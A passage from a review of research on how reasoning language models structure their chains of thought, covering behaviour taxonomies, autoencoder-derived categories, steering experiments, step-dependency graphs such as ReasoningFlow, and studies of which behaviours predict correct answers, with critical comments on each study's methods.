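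The list of behaviours was fairly stable for the one pair they tested repeatedly, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Five runs produced 93 behaviours, which fell into 17 groups, and 11 of them appeared in at least four runs. But all the runs used Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator, so another annotator might have produced a different list.

### Rewriting a model's traces

Chen and colleagues then asked whether smaller Qwen3 models would do better if they reasoned more like the largest one. For each behaviour, they calculated how the odds of answering a GPQA question correctly changed when a trace showed it. For example, Qwen3-32B checked its solution against the answer options about three times as often as Qwen3-1.7B. When the smaller model did so, its odds of answering correctly were 2.78 times as high. Most behaviours typical of the larger model were associated with correct answers.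 One exception was writing out molecular structures, which was associated with errors even in Qwen3-32B.

Telling the models how to reason did not work. Almost all of them failed to reliably begin their traces with a particular sentence when asked. The researchers therefore had each model rewrite its own traces. The model summarized a trace as a list of steps, edited the list to add behaviours associated with correct answers and remove those associated with errors, expanded the edited list into a full trace, and answered the question from that trace. As a control, it also expanded the summary without editing it.

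The edited traces raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B by 3.3% to 5.7%. Qwen3-1.7B was less accurate with the edited traces than with its original ones, because summarizing and expanding the traces had already lowered its accuracy a lot. It was still more accurate with the edited traces than with the unedited control.

The control shows that summarizing alone did not produce the gains. But editing also gives a model a second look at its solution, and the model might correct mistakes regardless of the instructions it receives. Having the models edit their summaries to follow unrelated instructions would have tested this. The researchers also chose the behaviours from traces on the same benchmark, so the gains may not carry over to other questions.

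### Clustering sentences by activations

LOT's annotator works from the text of the traces. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead group sentences by the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. They averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences from traces on exam questions in many subjects.

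They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each list of activations with a few features and tries to rebuild the list from them:

z = Top3(E(x − a))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the average activation of a sentence, and E, D, a and b are weights that the network learns. Top3 keeps the three strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and the rebuilt activation x̂. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50 features, far fewer than sparse autoencoders usually use to pick out fine detail, so each feature has to cover a broad type of sentence. Each feature becomes a category, and OpenAI's o4-mini writes its title and description after reading 200 example sentences.

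The researchers repeated this with different numbers of features and at six layers of each model. GPT-4.1-mini scored the resulting sets of categories in three ways:

- Consistency is how accurately it can tell from a description which sentences belong to the category.
- Completeness is how well sentences fit the categories they have, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that it considers clearly different in function.

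The average of these scores tended to rise with the number of features, but more slowly after a certain point. Venhoff and colleagues chose a number near that point for each model, which gave between 5 and 15 categories, with five for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The last column of the table adds the closest category in ThinkARM.

| Category | Typical content | Closest in ThinkARM |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric Computation | Arithmetic, algebra and unit conversions | Implement |
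| Conditional Reasoning | "If-then" scenarios and tentative alternatives | Explore |
| Problem Restatement | Rephrasing the task and listing the given data | Read |
| Metacognitive Markers | Short remarks such as "Hmm", "Wait" or "Let me think" | Monitor |
| Recall of Domain Knowledge | Facts, definitions and laws from memory | Analyze |

It is encouraging that an algorithm working from activations produces groups close to some of Schoenfeld's. But none of its categories covers verification, although ThinkARM found a substantial share of it in every model with open traces. Checks may well be spread over Metacognitive Markers and Numeric Computation. The completeness score might not reveal this, since it only rates how well sentences fit the existing categories.

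R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on the same examples as the 14B model, but Venhoff and colleagues used 15 categories for its reasoning, including one for verifying intermediate results and another for drawing conclusions. The difference between the two sets of categories may be due more to the number of categories than to how the two models reason.

The researchers tested stability by training an autoencoder with 15 features five times on another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. On average, 93% of the features in one run had a match in another, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means that two features point in the same direction). But they also report that, in general, different features within a single autoencoder had similarities near 1. If that was true of these five autoencoders, even unrelated features could have counted as matches.

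### Steering a base model

Venhoff and colleagues used these categories to study what a base model learns when further training turns it into a reasoning model. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. As long as both would choose the same next token, the base model continues on its own. When they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category that is most active in the reasoning model, and the researchers steer the base model by adding a vector for that category to its activations:

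h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the base model's activation, v is the category's vector, and α is a strength that a small network sets for each position. The researchers trained the vectors and this network to make the base model predict the tokens in the reasoning model's traces.

They measured success by how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid makes up:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

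On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 97.2% of the problems correctly and its base model answered 77.3%. The hybrid answered 81.7%, closing 22% of the gap.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
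| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

Four models trained only with reinforcement learning recovered 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for four distilled models, although the results in their table average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model can already produce, while distillation teaches it new behaviours.

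The 32B models are the best evidence for this. They all started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy, yet steering worked much better for the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled models' low scores could also come from limitations in their method for training the steering vectors. The experiment cannot show which group R1 belongs to, because DeepSeek trained it with both fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning.

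For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the experiment barely used most of the categories. On MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens received the vector for Problem Restatement and 17% the one for Metacognitive Markers. Less than 1% received the vector for Numeric Computation, which is strange for a set of mathematics problems. The autoencoder was trained on averages over whole sentences but had to classify single tokens, which may have made its classifications less reliable.

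The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered, using Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B and 32B. The figures below are averages over GSM8K and MATH500, and a negative value means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% for both models |
| Vector from a random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions instead of learned vectors | −28% (1.5B), −13% (32B) |
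| Random directions and random categories | −8% (1.5B), −1% (32B) |
| Steering at random positions | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |

Choosing the right category clearly helped these two models. But even a vector from a random category recovered at least a fifth of the gap, so part of the effect does not depend on the category. Training made all the vectors push the base model towards the reasoning model's wording, which might be enough to help a little. Venhoff and colleagues did not run these controls on any model distilled from R1, so there is much less evidence that those models' categories matter as much.

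### Merging free labels

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) split traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B into 6,897 steps at blank lines and had GPT-4o-mini label the type of each step without a preset list. This produced 162 different labels for one model and 179 for the other. The researchers merged these by hand into 13 types (14 by another of their counts), including definition recall, formula substitution, exploration, self-talk and verification.

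Merging labels takes judgment. In Belkhiter and colleagues' examples, the label "Confirmation" became part of verification for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but part of self-talk for QwQ-32B. They acknowledge that they did not compare the final labels with human ones. GPT-4o-mini's labels were quite consistent over five runs, with a kappa of 0.78, but they agreed less with GPT-4o's (0.60) and much less with Mixtral-8x22B's (0.39).

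The researchers wanted to know when a model could stop reasoning. They asked for its current answer after every step and found that, in traces that ended correctly, it first gave the right answer about a third of the way through on average. Restating the problem and recalling definitions were more common before that point, and verification and final conclusions were more common after it. They call the first two types constructive and the last two evaluative, and track the balance between them:

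R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

When R stays below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the model has to answer. This reduced token use by 20% to 50% with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. On the harder problems of BeyondAIME, accuracy fell by 4% to 14%.

Belkhiter and colleagues interpret the change in step types as a shift from building an answer to evaluating it. Part of the change would occur anyway, because models usually restate a problem early and state a conclusion late, whether or not they have found the right answer. Belkhiter and colleagues looked only at traces that ended correctly, so they could not compare the change in these traces with any change in traces where the model never finds the answer.

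*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) labels whole traces. The researchers used a language model to generate 4,057 contrasts between opposite strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up analysis, from traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two other models. They converted each contrast into a vector that represents its meaning, then used clustering to reduce the list to six. One of the six concerns how a model verifies its work, and another concerns how it develops ideas. Each trace receives one of two labels for each of the six contrasts.

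Human evaluators found the results of each stage reasonable for 92% to 97% of the traces they read, but accepted an analysis based on Gandhi's four behaviours in only 51% of cases. Each trace had only one evaluator, who inspected the results rather than coding the trace independently.

Other tasks produced other contrasts, such as the one on safety tests between censoring content and discussing it openly. Lee and colleagues also trained models on different kinds of data and found that the format of the questions affected strategy much more than their subject did. Models trained on multiple-choice questions wrote shorter, more structured traces, while those trained on open questions wrote longer ones with frequent checks.

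They also used the contrasts to improve answers, by telling models to follow the strategies that had most often led to correct ones. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. However, the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen. A retry with randomly chosen strategies is therefore a fairer baseline than the uninstructed score, and it did less well than the retry with the most successful strategies.

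### How much of the human template remains

Some human categories entered these studies through the prompts. LOT's prompt includes Gandhi's four behaviours as examples and lists six stages to analyse, from problem definition and an initial response to solution verification. These stages closely resemble the stages of human reasoning listed by Marjanović and colleagues. The prompt also includes an instruction not to be limited to known categories, and the Python functions and structural formulas show that the annotator sometimes went beyond them.

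The prompt that Venhoff and colleagues used to name categories has an optional place for five examples. They do not print the examples, but the resulting descriptions repeatedly exclude planning, proposing hypotheses, stating assumptions, recalling definitions and expressing uncertainty. These five were probably the examples in o4-mini's prompt. They could have affected how o4-mini described the groups of sentences, though not how the autoencoder formed them.

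A test of the titles suggests a similar influence. A person who had not seen o4-mini's titles wrote their own for the 15 categories of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Eight matched o4-mini's, six matched partly and one did not. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the type of thinking. For example, the person called one category "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini called it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's titles more useful, but their prompt had asked it to identify a "cognitive function". The sentences in a category may be similar in both subject and function, and the autoencoder does not determine which the title should describe.

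Categories made to fit particular data are also harder to compare. LOT produces a new list for each pair of models, the autoencoder produces one for each model, and the CoT Encyclopedia produces one for each kind of task. ThinkARM's fixed scheme may miss a model's unusual behavior, but researchers can use it to compare how much verification two models do, because verification is defined the same way for both.

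## Mapping how steps depend on one another

Most of the schemes described so far turn a trace into a list of labels. The list shows the type and order of the steps, but not what each one builds on. A check may refer to a result from far back in the trace, and a model may abandon an attempt without using anything from it later.

Here is an invented six-step trace. The problem is to find the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 cm and a length of 6 cm.

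1. Half the perimeter is 10, so the width is 10 − 6 = 4.
2. Alternatively, I could find the diagonal, which is √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2.
3. That doesn't help with the area.
4. The area is 6 × 4 = 24.
5. Wait, is the width right? 2 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 20, so it is.
6. The answer is 24 square centimetres.

ThinkARM would probably label step 4 as Implement and step 5 as Verify, so someone who saw only the labels might assume the model was checking the area. The graph below leaves out the question and has an arrow from each step to every later step that uses it or comments on it.

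```
1 ──► 4 ──► 6
├───► 2 ──► 3
└───► 5
```

Step 5 checks the width from step 1. Tracing the arrows back from the answer leads to steps 4 and 1, so the answer uses nothing from the attempt with the diagonal. It doesn't use the check either, but a step off this path can still matter, since a failed check would probably have changed the answer.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argued for representing traces as graphs because labels alone don't show which earlier statement a model is verifying. They tried the idea on 30 traces, which they annotated by hand, and a much larger version followed in June 2026.

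### ReasoningFlow's steps and links

In the larger version, *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a node is usually a sentence. If two parts of a sentence do different jobs, such as calculating a value and then planning to check it, they become separate nodes. There are eight types of node, plus a label for the question itself.

| Type of step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps |
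| Planning | Announces what to do next |
| Reflection | Comments on earlier steps, as in "This is confusing" |
| Fact | Brings in general knowledge |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false |
| Example | Gives a specific case of a general idea |
| Conclusion | Proposes an answer to the question |

A link runs from an earlier step to a later one and has one of 14 labels, in four groups.

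| Group | Links |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (from a premise to its result), *execute* (from a plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact*, *exemplify* |
| Plan | *proceed* (from a step to the plan it prompts), *verify* (from a step to a plan to check it), *decompose* (from a plan to a smaller one), *backtrack* (from a plan to an alternative) |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative* or *uncertain* (from a step to a comment on it) |
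| Validate | *support* or *attack* (from a step to a later one that confirms or contradicts it) |

The links into a step should come from everything a reader needs to judge it, and nothing else. Step 5 of the example would become two nodes, the question about the width and the calculation. A *verify* link would run from step 1 to the question, and an *execute* link from the question to the calculation.

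### Human and automatic annotation

Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. Two people annotated each trace independently, using the same division into steps. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for the types of step and 0.919 for the links between steps. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

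The agreement figure for links covers every possible pair of steps, the great majority of which have no link. Alpha corrects for how rare links are, but not for how easy many are to guess. Two people who both tend to link a step to the one just before it will agree far more often than chance. Even so, the figure is better evidence of agreement than most trace studies offer.

Language models then annotated a larger set. They divided each trace into steps, labelled the steps, and looked for links into each step separately. Gemini 3 Flash labelled steps best, with an alpha of 0.82 against the human annotations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding links, but its alpha was only 0.68, well below the agreement between people. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the human links it found, was 0.65. These scores may be slightly inflated, because the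 researchers used disagreements from the same 31 traces to improve the instructions and examples in the prompts.

The Pro model failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces in the larger set, so the researchers used Flash for the links in those traces as well. Flash's F1 score for links was 0.58. A person later corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, and the corrected links matched the originals with an F1 of 0.87, but that person started from the model's answers, which makes agreement more likely.

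### How models and tasks differ

The 1,260 traces contain about 247,700 steps and come from R1, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-120B and two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 24 questions from ArgKP that ask for a position on a debatable statement, such as a ban on flag burning. Results pooled over all traces therefore mostly reflect GPQA.

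QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps per AIME problem, while Qwen2.5 averaged 29 per ArgKP question. The average number of links into each step varied much less, from 1.3 to 2.0, so even in long traces a step typically builds on only one or two earlier ones.

Lee and colleagues compared models by counting patterns made of two steps and the link between them, such as a Reasoning step with a *verify* link to a plan. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the proportions of these patterns differed between two models, with 0 meaning identical proportions. The divergence was 0.083 between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, but only 0.010 between R1 and QwQ-32B. Reasoning models thus use similar local patterns even when they start from different base models. Two traces could still combine the same patterns into different overall structures.

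The task made more difference than the model. AIME traces contain more chains of deduction, and ArgKP traces more plans that follow one another as the model lists its arguments. On GPQA, models more often reach the same conclusion again. The researchers attribute this to proposed answers changing less from one attempt to the next on GPQA than on AIME.

### What the final answer draws on

Lee and colleagues use the links to trace whether a step contributes to an answer, but publish the results only for steps that contain errors. They used Gemini 3 Flash to look for errors, giving it each step along with the steps within two links of it. In a manual check of 153 reported errors, 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly errors and 20% were not errors.

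| Model and task | Erroneous steps | Not used in an answer | Used in a correct answer | Used in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
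| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

For the three reasoning models, an average of 79.6% of the errors are in steps that don't lead to an answer. That average weights each row equally, and pooling all the errors gives about 83%. The share of all steps that go unused is probably lower, because models have a reason to abandon steps that contain errors. DeepSeek-V3's 90% on AIME is odd, since Lee and colleagues write that the models without reasoning training have low rates of unused errors there.

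These results are sensitive to missing links. If an annotator overlooked the link from step 1 to step 4 in the example, the width would seem to play no part in the answer. The researchers inspected 30 of the unused errors and found a missing link in three. In most of the others, the model had switched to a different strategy or corrected the step soon after. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of R1's AIME traces, the unused share stayed at about 90%, but the share of errors used in a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the division of the remaining errors is less reliable than the main finding.

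### Checks inside a first attempt

Marjanović and colleagues' reconstruction cycles begin after R1 has reached an interim answer. A graph can also record checks made partway through the first attempt. In ReasoningFlow, checks on intermediate steps occur 19.1 times per trace, and checks on a complete answer occur 6.1 times. Counting checks only in the later cycles would miss most of them.

Researchers can also use the links to compare a corrected step with its replacement. The automatic judge rated 64% of the original steps correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Corrections therefore improve the trace on average, but many of the replaced steps were already right.

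Comments such as "This seems off" also give some indication of whether a step is correct. In AIME and GPQA traces from the three reasoning models, 78% of steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66% with an uncertain comment and 46% with a negative one. On R1's AIME traces, the gap in correctness between steps with positive and negative comments was 29 points using Gemini's annotations but only 15 using GPT-5.1's.

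### Trees that predict correct answers

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns traces into trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree. The tool first has DeepSeek-V3 write a numbered sketch of the main steps, leaving out failed attempts and most checks. It then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch. Each match becomes a node whose depth is the step's number.

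If a thought belongs to a later step than the previous thought, it continues the current branch. Otherwise it starts a new branch from the most recent node one level higher. Each link is also labelled as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification, according to how the thought relates to the one just before it in the text, which may not be its parent in the tree.

The six-step trace would have three thoughts: step 1, steps 2 to 4, and steps 5 and 6. The diagonal and the area calculation would share a node. The recheck of the width would probably start a new branch from the root, beside step 1 but not linked to it. The tree would show that the model returned to an early stage, but not which result it checked.

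Jiang and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as its input, to predict from these trees whether an answer was correct. They used traces from five models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and compared the network with a logistic regression that used only the length of the trace. For R1, the network's accuracy averaged 77.1%, compared with 72.4% for the regression. Almost all of this improvement came from some of the tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 75.9%, but on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench it stayed at 81.8%.

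The tree's shape may not account for all of this. The network also received a running count of tokens at every node, and it can learn more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. Traces for harder problems may have a typical shape, so the network could be recognizing difficulty.

A second experiment controls for difficulty by choosing among ten answers to the same problem. On difficult LiveCodeBench problems, picking R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answer by its tree gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for picking the shortest answer. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 problems, in which case the difference would be three problems. On mathematics, a majority vote among the ten answers gave 80.4%, and weighting the votes by the tree scores raised this to 82.5%. For QwQ-32B, the weighted vote was no better than the plain one.

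A classifier can also use the trees to tell models apart. On mathematics problems, it could tell R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from R1 68% of the time and from Grok-3-mini-beta 93% of the time. But Jiang and colleagues split Grok's traces at a longer list of expressions, which may account for part of the 93% result.

### Graphs of hidden states

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (*Topology of Reasoning*, 2025) build graphs from a model's hidden states, the activations inside its layers. They average the hidden states over each line of a trace, then group the lines from all the traces into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node, and a link between two nodes means only that a line in one cluster came directly before a line in the other.

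One cluster contains multiplications and another contains lines starting with "Wait". A "cycle" in this graph is a return to a cluster after leaving it, so two unrelated multiplications with an addition between them can form one. This kind of cycle has little in common with a reconstruction cycle. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had cycles in all of its AIME traces, but Minegishi and colleagues found that it sometimes switched back and forth between languages, which they think explains some of the cycles.

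They compared models distilled from R1 with the base models they came from. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B returned to a cluster about five times per trace, more often than its base model did, and its graphs had larger diameters. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes, and the researchers interpret it as the breadth of the model's exploration. The graphs also scored about six times as high on a small-world index, which is high when nodes form tight groups but short paths still connect them:

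S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

Here C measures how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, L is the average path length, and C_rand and L_rand are their expected values in a random graph.

As with ThinkARM's label sequences, length could explain much of the difference in cycles, since a longer text has more chances to return to a cluster. Minegishi and colleagues do not compare texts of equal length. The diameters and path lengths they report also add up distances between hidden states, which can be larger in one model or layer because its activations are larger. The scale of the activations also affects the small-world index, because L_rand counts links instead of adding up distances.

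### Three different kinds of graph

| Study | Node | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A sentence or part of one | An annotator's judgment of how a later step relates to an earlier one |
| Jiang and colleagues | A passage between cue words, matched to a step in a sketch | A place in the tree, set by the order and depth of the passages |
| Minegishi and colleagues | A cluster of lines with similar hidden states | One line following another |

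Because of these differences, results about branches or cycles in one study do not confirm similar results in another. Even similar kinds of graph can give conflicting results. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reports that traces are mostly linear, with occasional branches, and that separate lines of reasoning seldom merge. In ReasoningFlow, the average step has more than one incoming link, so merging must be common. Differences in how finely the researchers divide a trace and what they count as a link may be enough to explain the conflict.

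None of the three kinds of link proves that one step caused another. A ReasoningFlow link records how an annotator reads the text. Lee and colleagues tested whether these links match influence inside the model. They prevented QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 from attending to one step and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the tokens in a later step. These scores predicted ReasoningFlow's links little better than a rule that connects each step to the few before it. Among 30 high-scoring pairs without a link, only seven were annotation errors.

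These masking tests have limits too, but the mismatch is a reason not to read the arrows as causes. In the six-step example, the text derives the area from the width, but the model might have arrived at 24 before it wrote step 1, and the graph would look the same.

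## Whether the coded steps affect the answer

Labelling a step or drawing an arrow between steps doesn't show whether the model would have given a different answer without that step. Some researchers look for an effect by comparing traces that contain a behaviour with traces that don't, as in ThinkARM's regression. Others change the trace, the prompt, the model's activations or its training, and see what happens to the output.

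### Common behaviours and useful ones

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether the behaviours that are more common in reasoning models are also associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accept only text, and seven also accept images. GPT-4o coded each response as a whole, recording whether each of nine behaviours occurred in it.

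For each behaviour *b*, the researchers calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

For example, 71.3% of the text models' responses with self-correction were correct, compared with 58.9% of those without it, a Lift of 12.4 points. The table shows how common each behaviour was on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and its Lift across all three text benchmarks. The last column comes from a separate test in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 250 problems eight times each. It shows the average difference in accuracy between traces with and without the behaviour on the same problem.

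| Behaviour | What GPT-4o looked for | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | Uses suitable facts or methods | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 |
| Confidence calibration | Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-awareness | Recognizes missing information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +18.7 |
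| Goal tracking | Keeps track of progress | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | +40.5 |
| Evidence citation | Bases claims on the question | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | +29.9 |
| Planning | Breaks the problem into parts | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +12.0 |
| Self-correction | Revises an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | Considers alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | Expresses doubt or confusion | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

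The three behaviours that are much more common in reasoning models have the lowest Lift. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning does not particularly favour the behaviours most closely associated with success. They add that a behaviour with high Lift may not cause correct answers, since a model may show it because it is already heading towards the correct answer.

The result for confidence calibration is suspiciously strong. Text responses with this label were correct 99.6% of the time, and GPT-4o gave it to only 0.6% of the incorrect ones. A wrong response that expresses doubt about its argument should also count as well calibrated. But GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer, which makes it easy to label any confident trace with a wrong answer overconfident. The calibration label may therefore partly reflect whether the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues point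 out that the label was rare among lucky guesses, which are correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so this is not an independent check.

Difficulty can distort Lift in the other direction. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and expressing doubt has no effect on its answers. It expresses doubt in 20 of 100 easy traces and 80 of 100 hard ones. Of the 100 traces with doubt, 18 + 32 = 50 are correct, compared with 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 without it. Doubt therefore has a Lift of −30 points only because the model expresses it more often on hard problems.

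The same-problem comparison removes this distortion, and the negative result for doubt disappears. Self-correction moves above planning and self-awareness, and it ranked third of the nine behaviours in a similar test on problems with images. This weakens the conclusion for self-correction, which is much more common in reasoning models and is a fairly good sign of a correct answer when the problem is held constant.

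Self-correction is hard to judge from a single average because a model usually has to make a mistake before it can correct one. Among responses in which GPT-4o found at least one fault, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without.

### Failed branches

The robe trace from GSM8K repeats a calculation that was already right, while other traces spend many steps on approaches that lead nowhere. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) separates these two kinds of extra text. Across ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, longer traces were less accurate, and so were traces with more review, meaning returns to earlier steps. A third measure predicted correct answers better than either:

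Failed-Step Fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

In the six-step rectangle example, the attempt with the diagonal takes up steps 2 and 3, so the fraction is 2/6, or about 0.33. Rechecking the width counts as review but not as failure.

The researchers also used each measure to rank several traces for the same problem and choose an answer. Ranking by the Failed-Step Fraction improved accuracy the most. Comparing traces for the same problem gives better evidence than comparing across problems, because it holds difficulty constant. Still, a model that is struggling in one attempt will both abandon more branches and make more mistakes, so the abandoned branches may not cause the mistakes.

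They therefore edited traces to remove the failed branches, and accuracy rose significantly. They conclude that a failed branch biases the reasoning after it. If so, a step can affect the answer without contributing to it. ReasoningFlow's graphs had shown that most erroneous steps have no path to an answer, but those steps remain in the text the model uses to generate every later token. Removing a branch also shortens that text, so a useful comparison would be to cut an equal amount of harmless repetition.

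### Checks after the first answer

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at whether R1 changes its first answer when reviewing it. They coded 277,534 steps from R1's traces on mathematics problems, treating each paragraph as a step. Their 17 categories fall into five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. A step can have more than one label.

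The reflection group has four categories:

- Self-monitoring means looking back for errors.
- Causal attribution means working out why an attempt succeeded or failed.
- Counterfactual thinking means asking what would have happened under different conditions.
- Strategy regulation means changing the approach in response to what went wrong.

R1's reflection was mostly self-monitoring and seldom identified why an attempt had failed. Its checks after a first answer corrected a wrong answer in only five cases, all of them formatting fixes. QwQ-32B's checks corrected no wrong answers and replaced three right ones with wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that in most cases the model largely repeated its earlier reasoning.

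This is good evidence that many late checks have little effect, at least on problems like these. It does not cover checks made during a first attempt, which are about three times as common in ReasoningFlow's graphs as checks on a complete answer. Counting changed answers would miss errors caught before the first answer.

The study also found that correct traces had a larger share of information organization, in which the model restates earlier results it needs. Hypotheses came later in incorrect traces, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that models turn to poorly supported ideas after other attempts fail. Late hypotheses may reflect difficulty more than they cause it, since a model that has found a solution no longer needs to propose hypotheses.

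These comparisons rest mainly on the automatic labels. Humans coded only 30 of the traces, and in those the range of plausible differences includes zero for each of the four main categories. The human coders also started from the automatic annotator's labels, so the two sets are not fully independent.

### Asking for different behaviour

Chen and colleagues next tried to make reflection more effective. They took 62 traces in which R1 or QwQ-32B had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each one off after that answer. They then prompted the models, with instructions and examples, to use causal attribution, counterfactual thinking and strategy regulation. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

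The models could evidently solve many problems that they had still got wrong after checking their own work. But the experiment does not show which kind of reflection helped, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a model to explain a failure may also reveal that its answer is wrong, which is information it lacks when checking its own work. A plain request to try again would help separate these effects. The experiment also used only cases that began with wrong answers, so it does not measure how many right answers the same request would turn wrong.

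Nyandwi and colleagues tried two prompts on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In one, they encouraged the high-Lift behaviours of confidence calibration, knowledge alignment and self-awareness. In the other, they told the model to express doubt at every step.

| Prompt | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 84.8% | 58.4% | 49.1% |
| High-Lift behaviours | 90.6% | 62.0% | 49.8% |
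| Doubt at every step | 80.2% | 46.3% | 45.6% |

The accuracies are in the order expected from the Lift values, although the differences on GPQA are not statistically significant. On MATH-500, however, the high-Lift prompt raised calibration only from 58.6% to 62.0% of traces and slightly reduced self-awareness, while expressions of uncertainty dropped from 55.0% to 33.8%. The improvement in accuracy might come from less hedging or from better general advice. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because each prompt changes several properties of a trace at once.

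The prompt that demanded doubt raised the frequency of doubt to 97.6% on MATH-500. Expressing doubt in every step is very different from expressing it when a calculation gives a strange result, so the lower accuracy is only weak evidence of whether the model's ordinary expressions of doubt do any harm.

### Replacing one sentence

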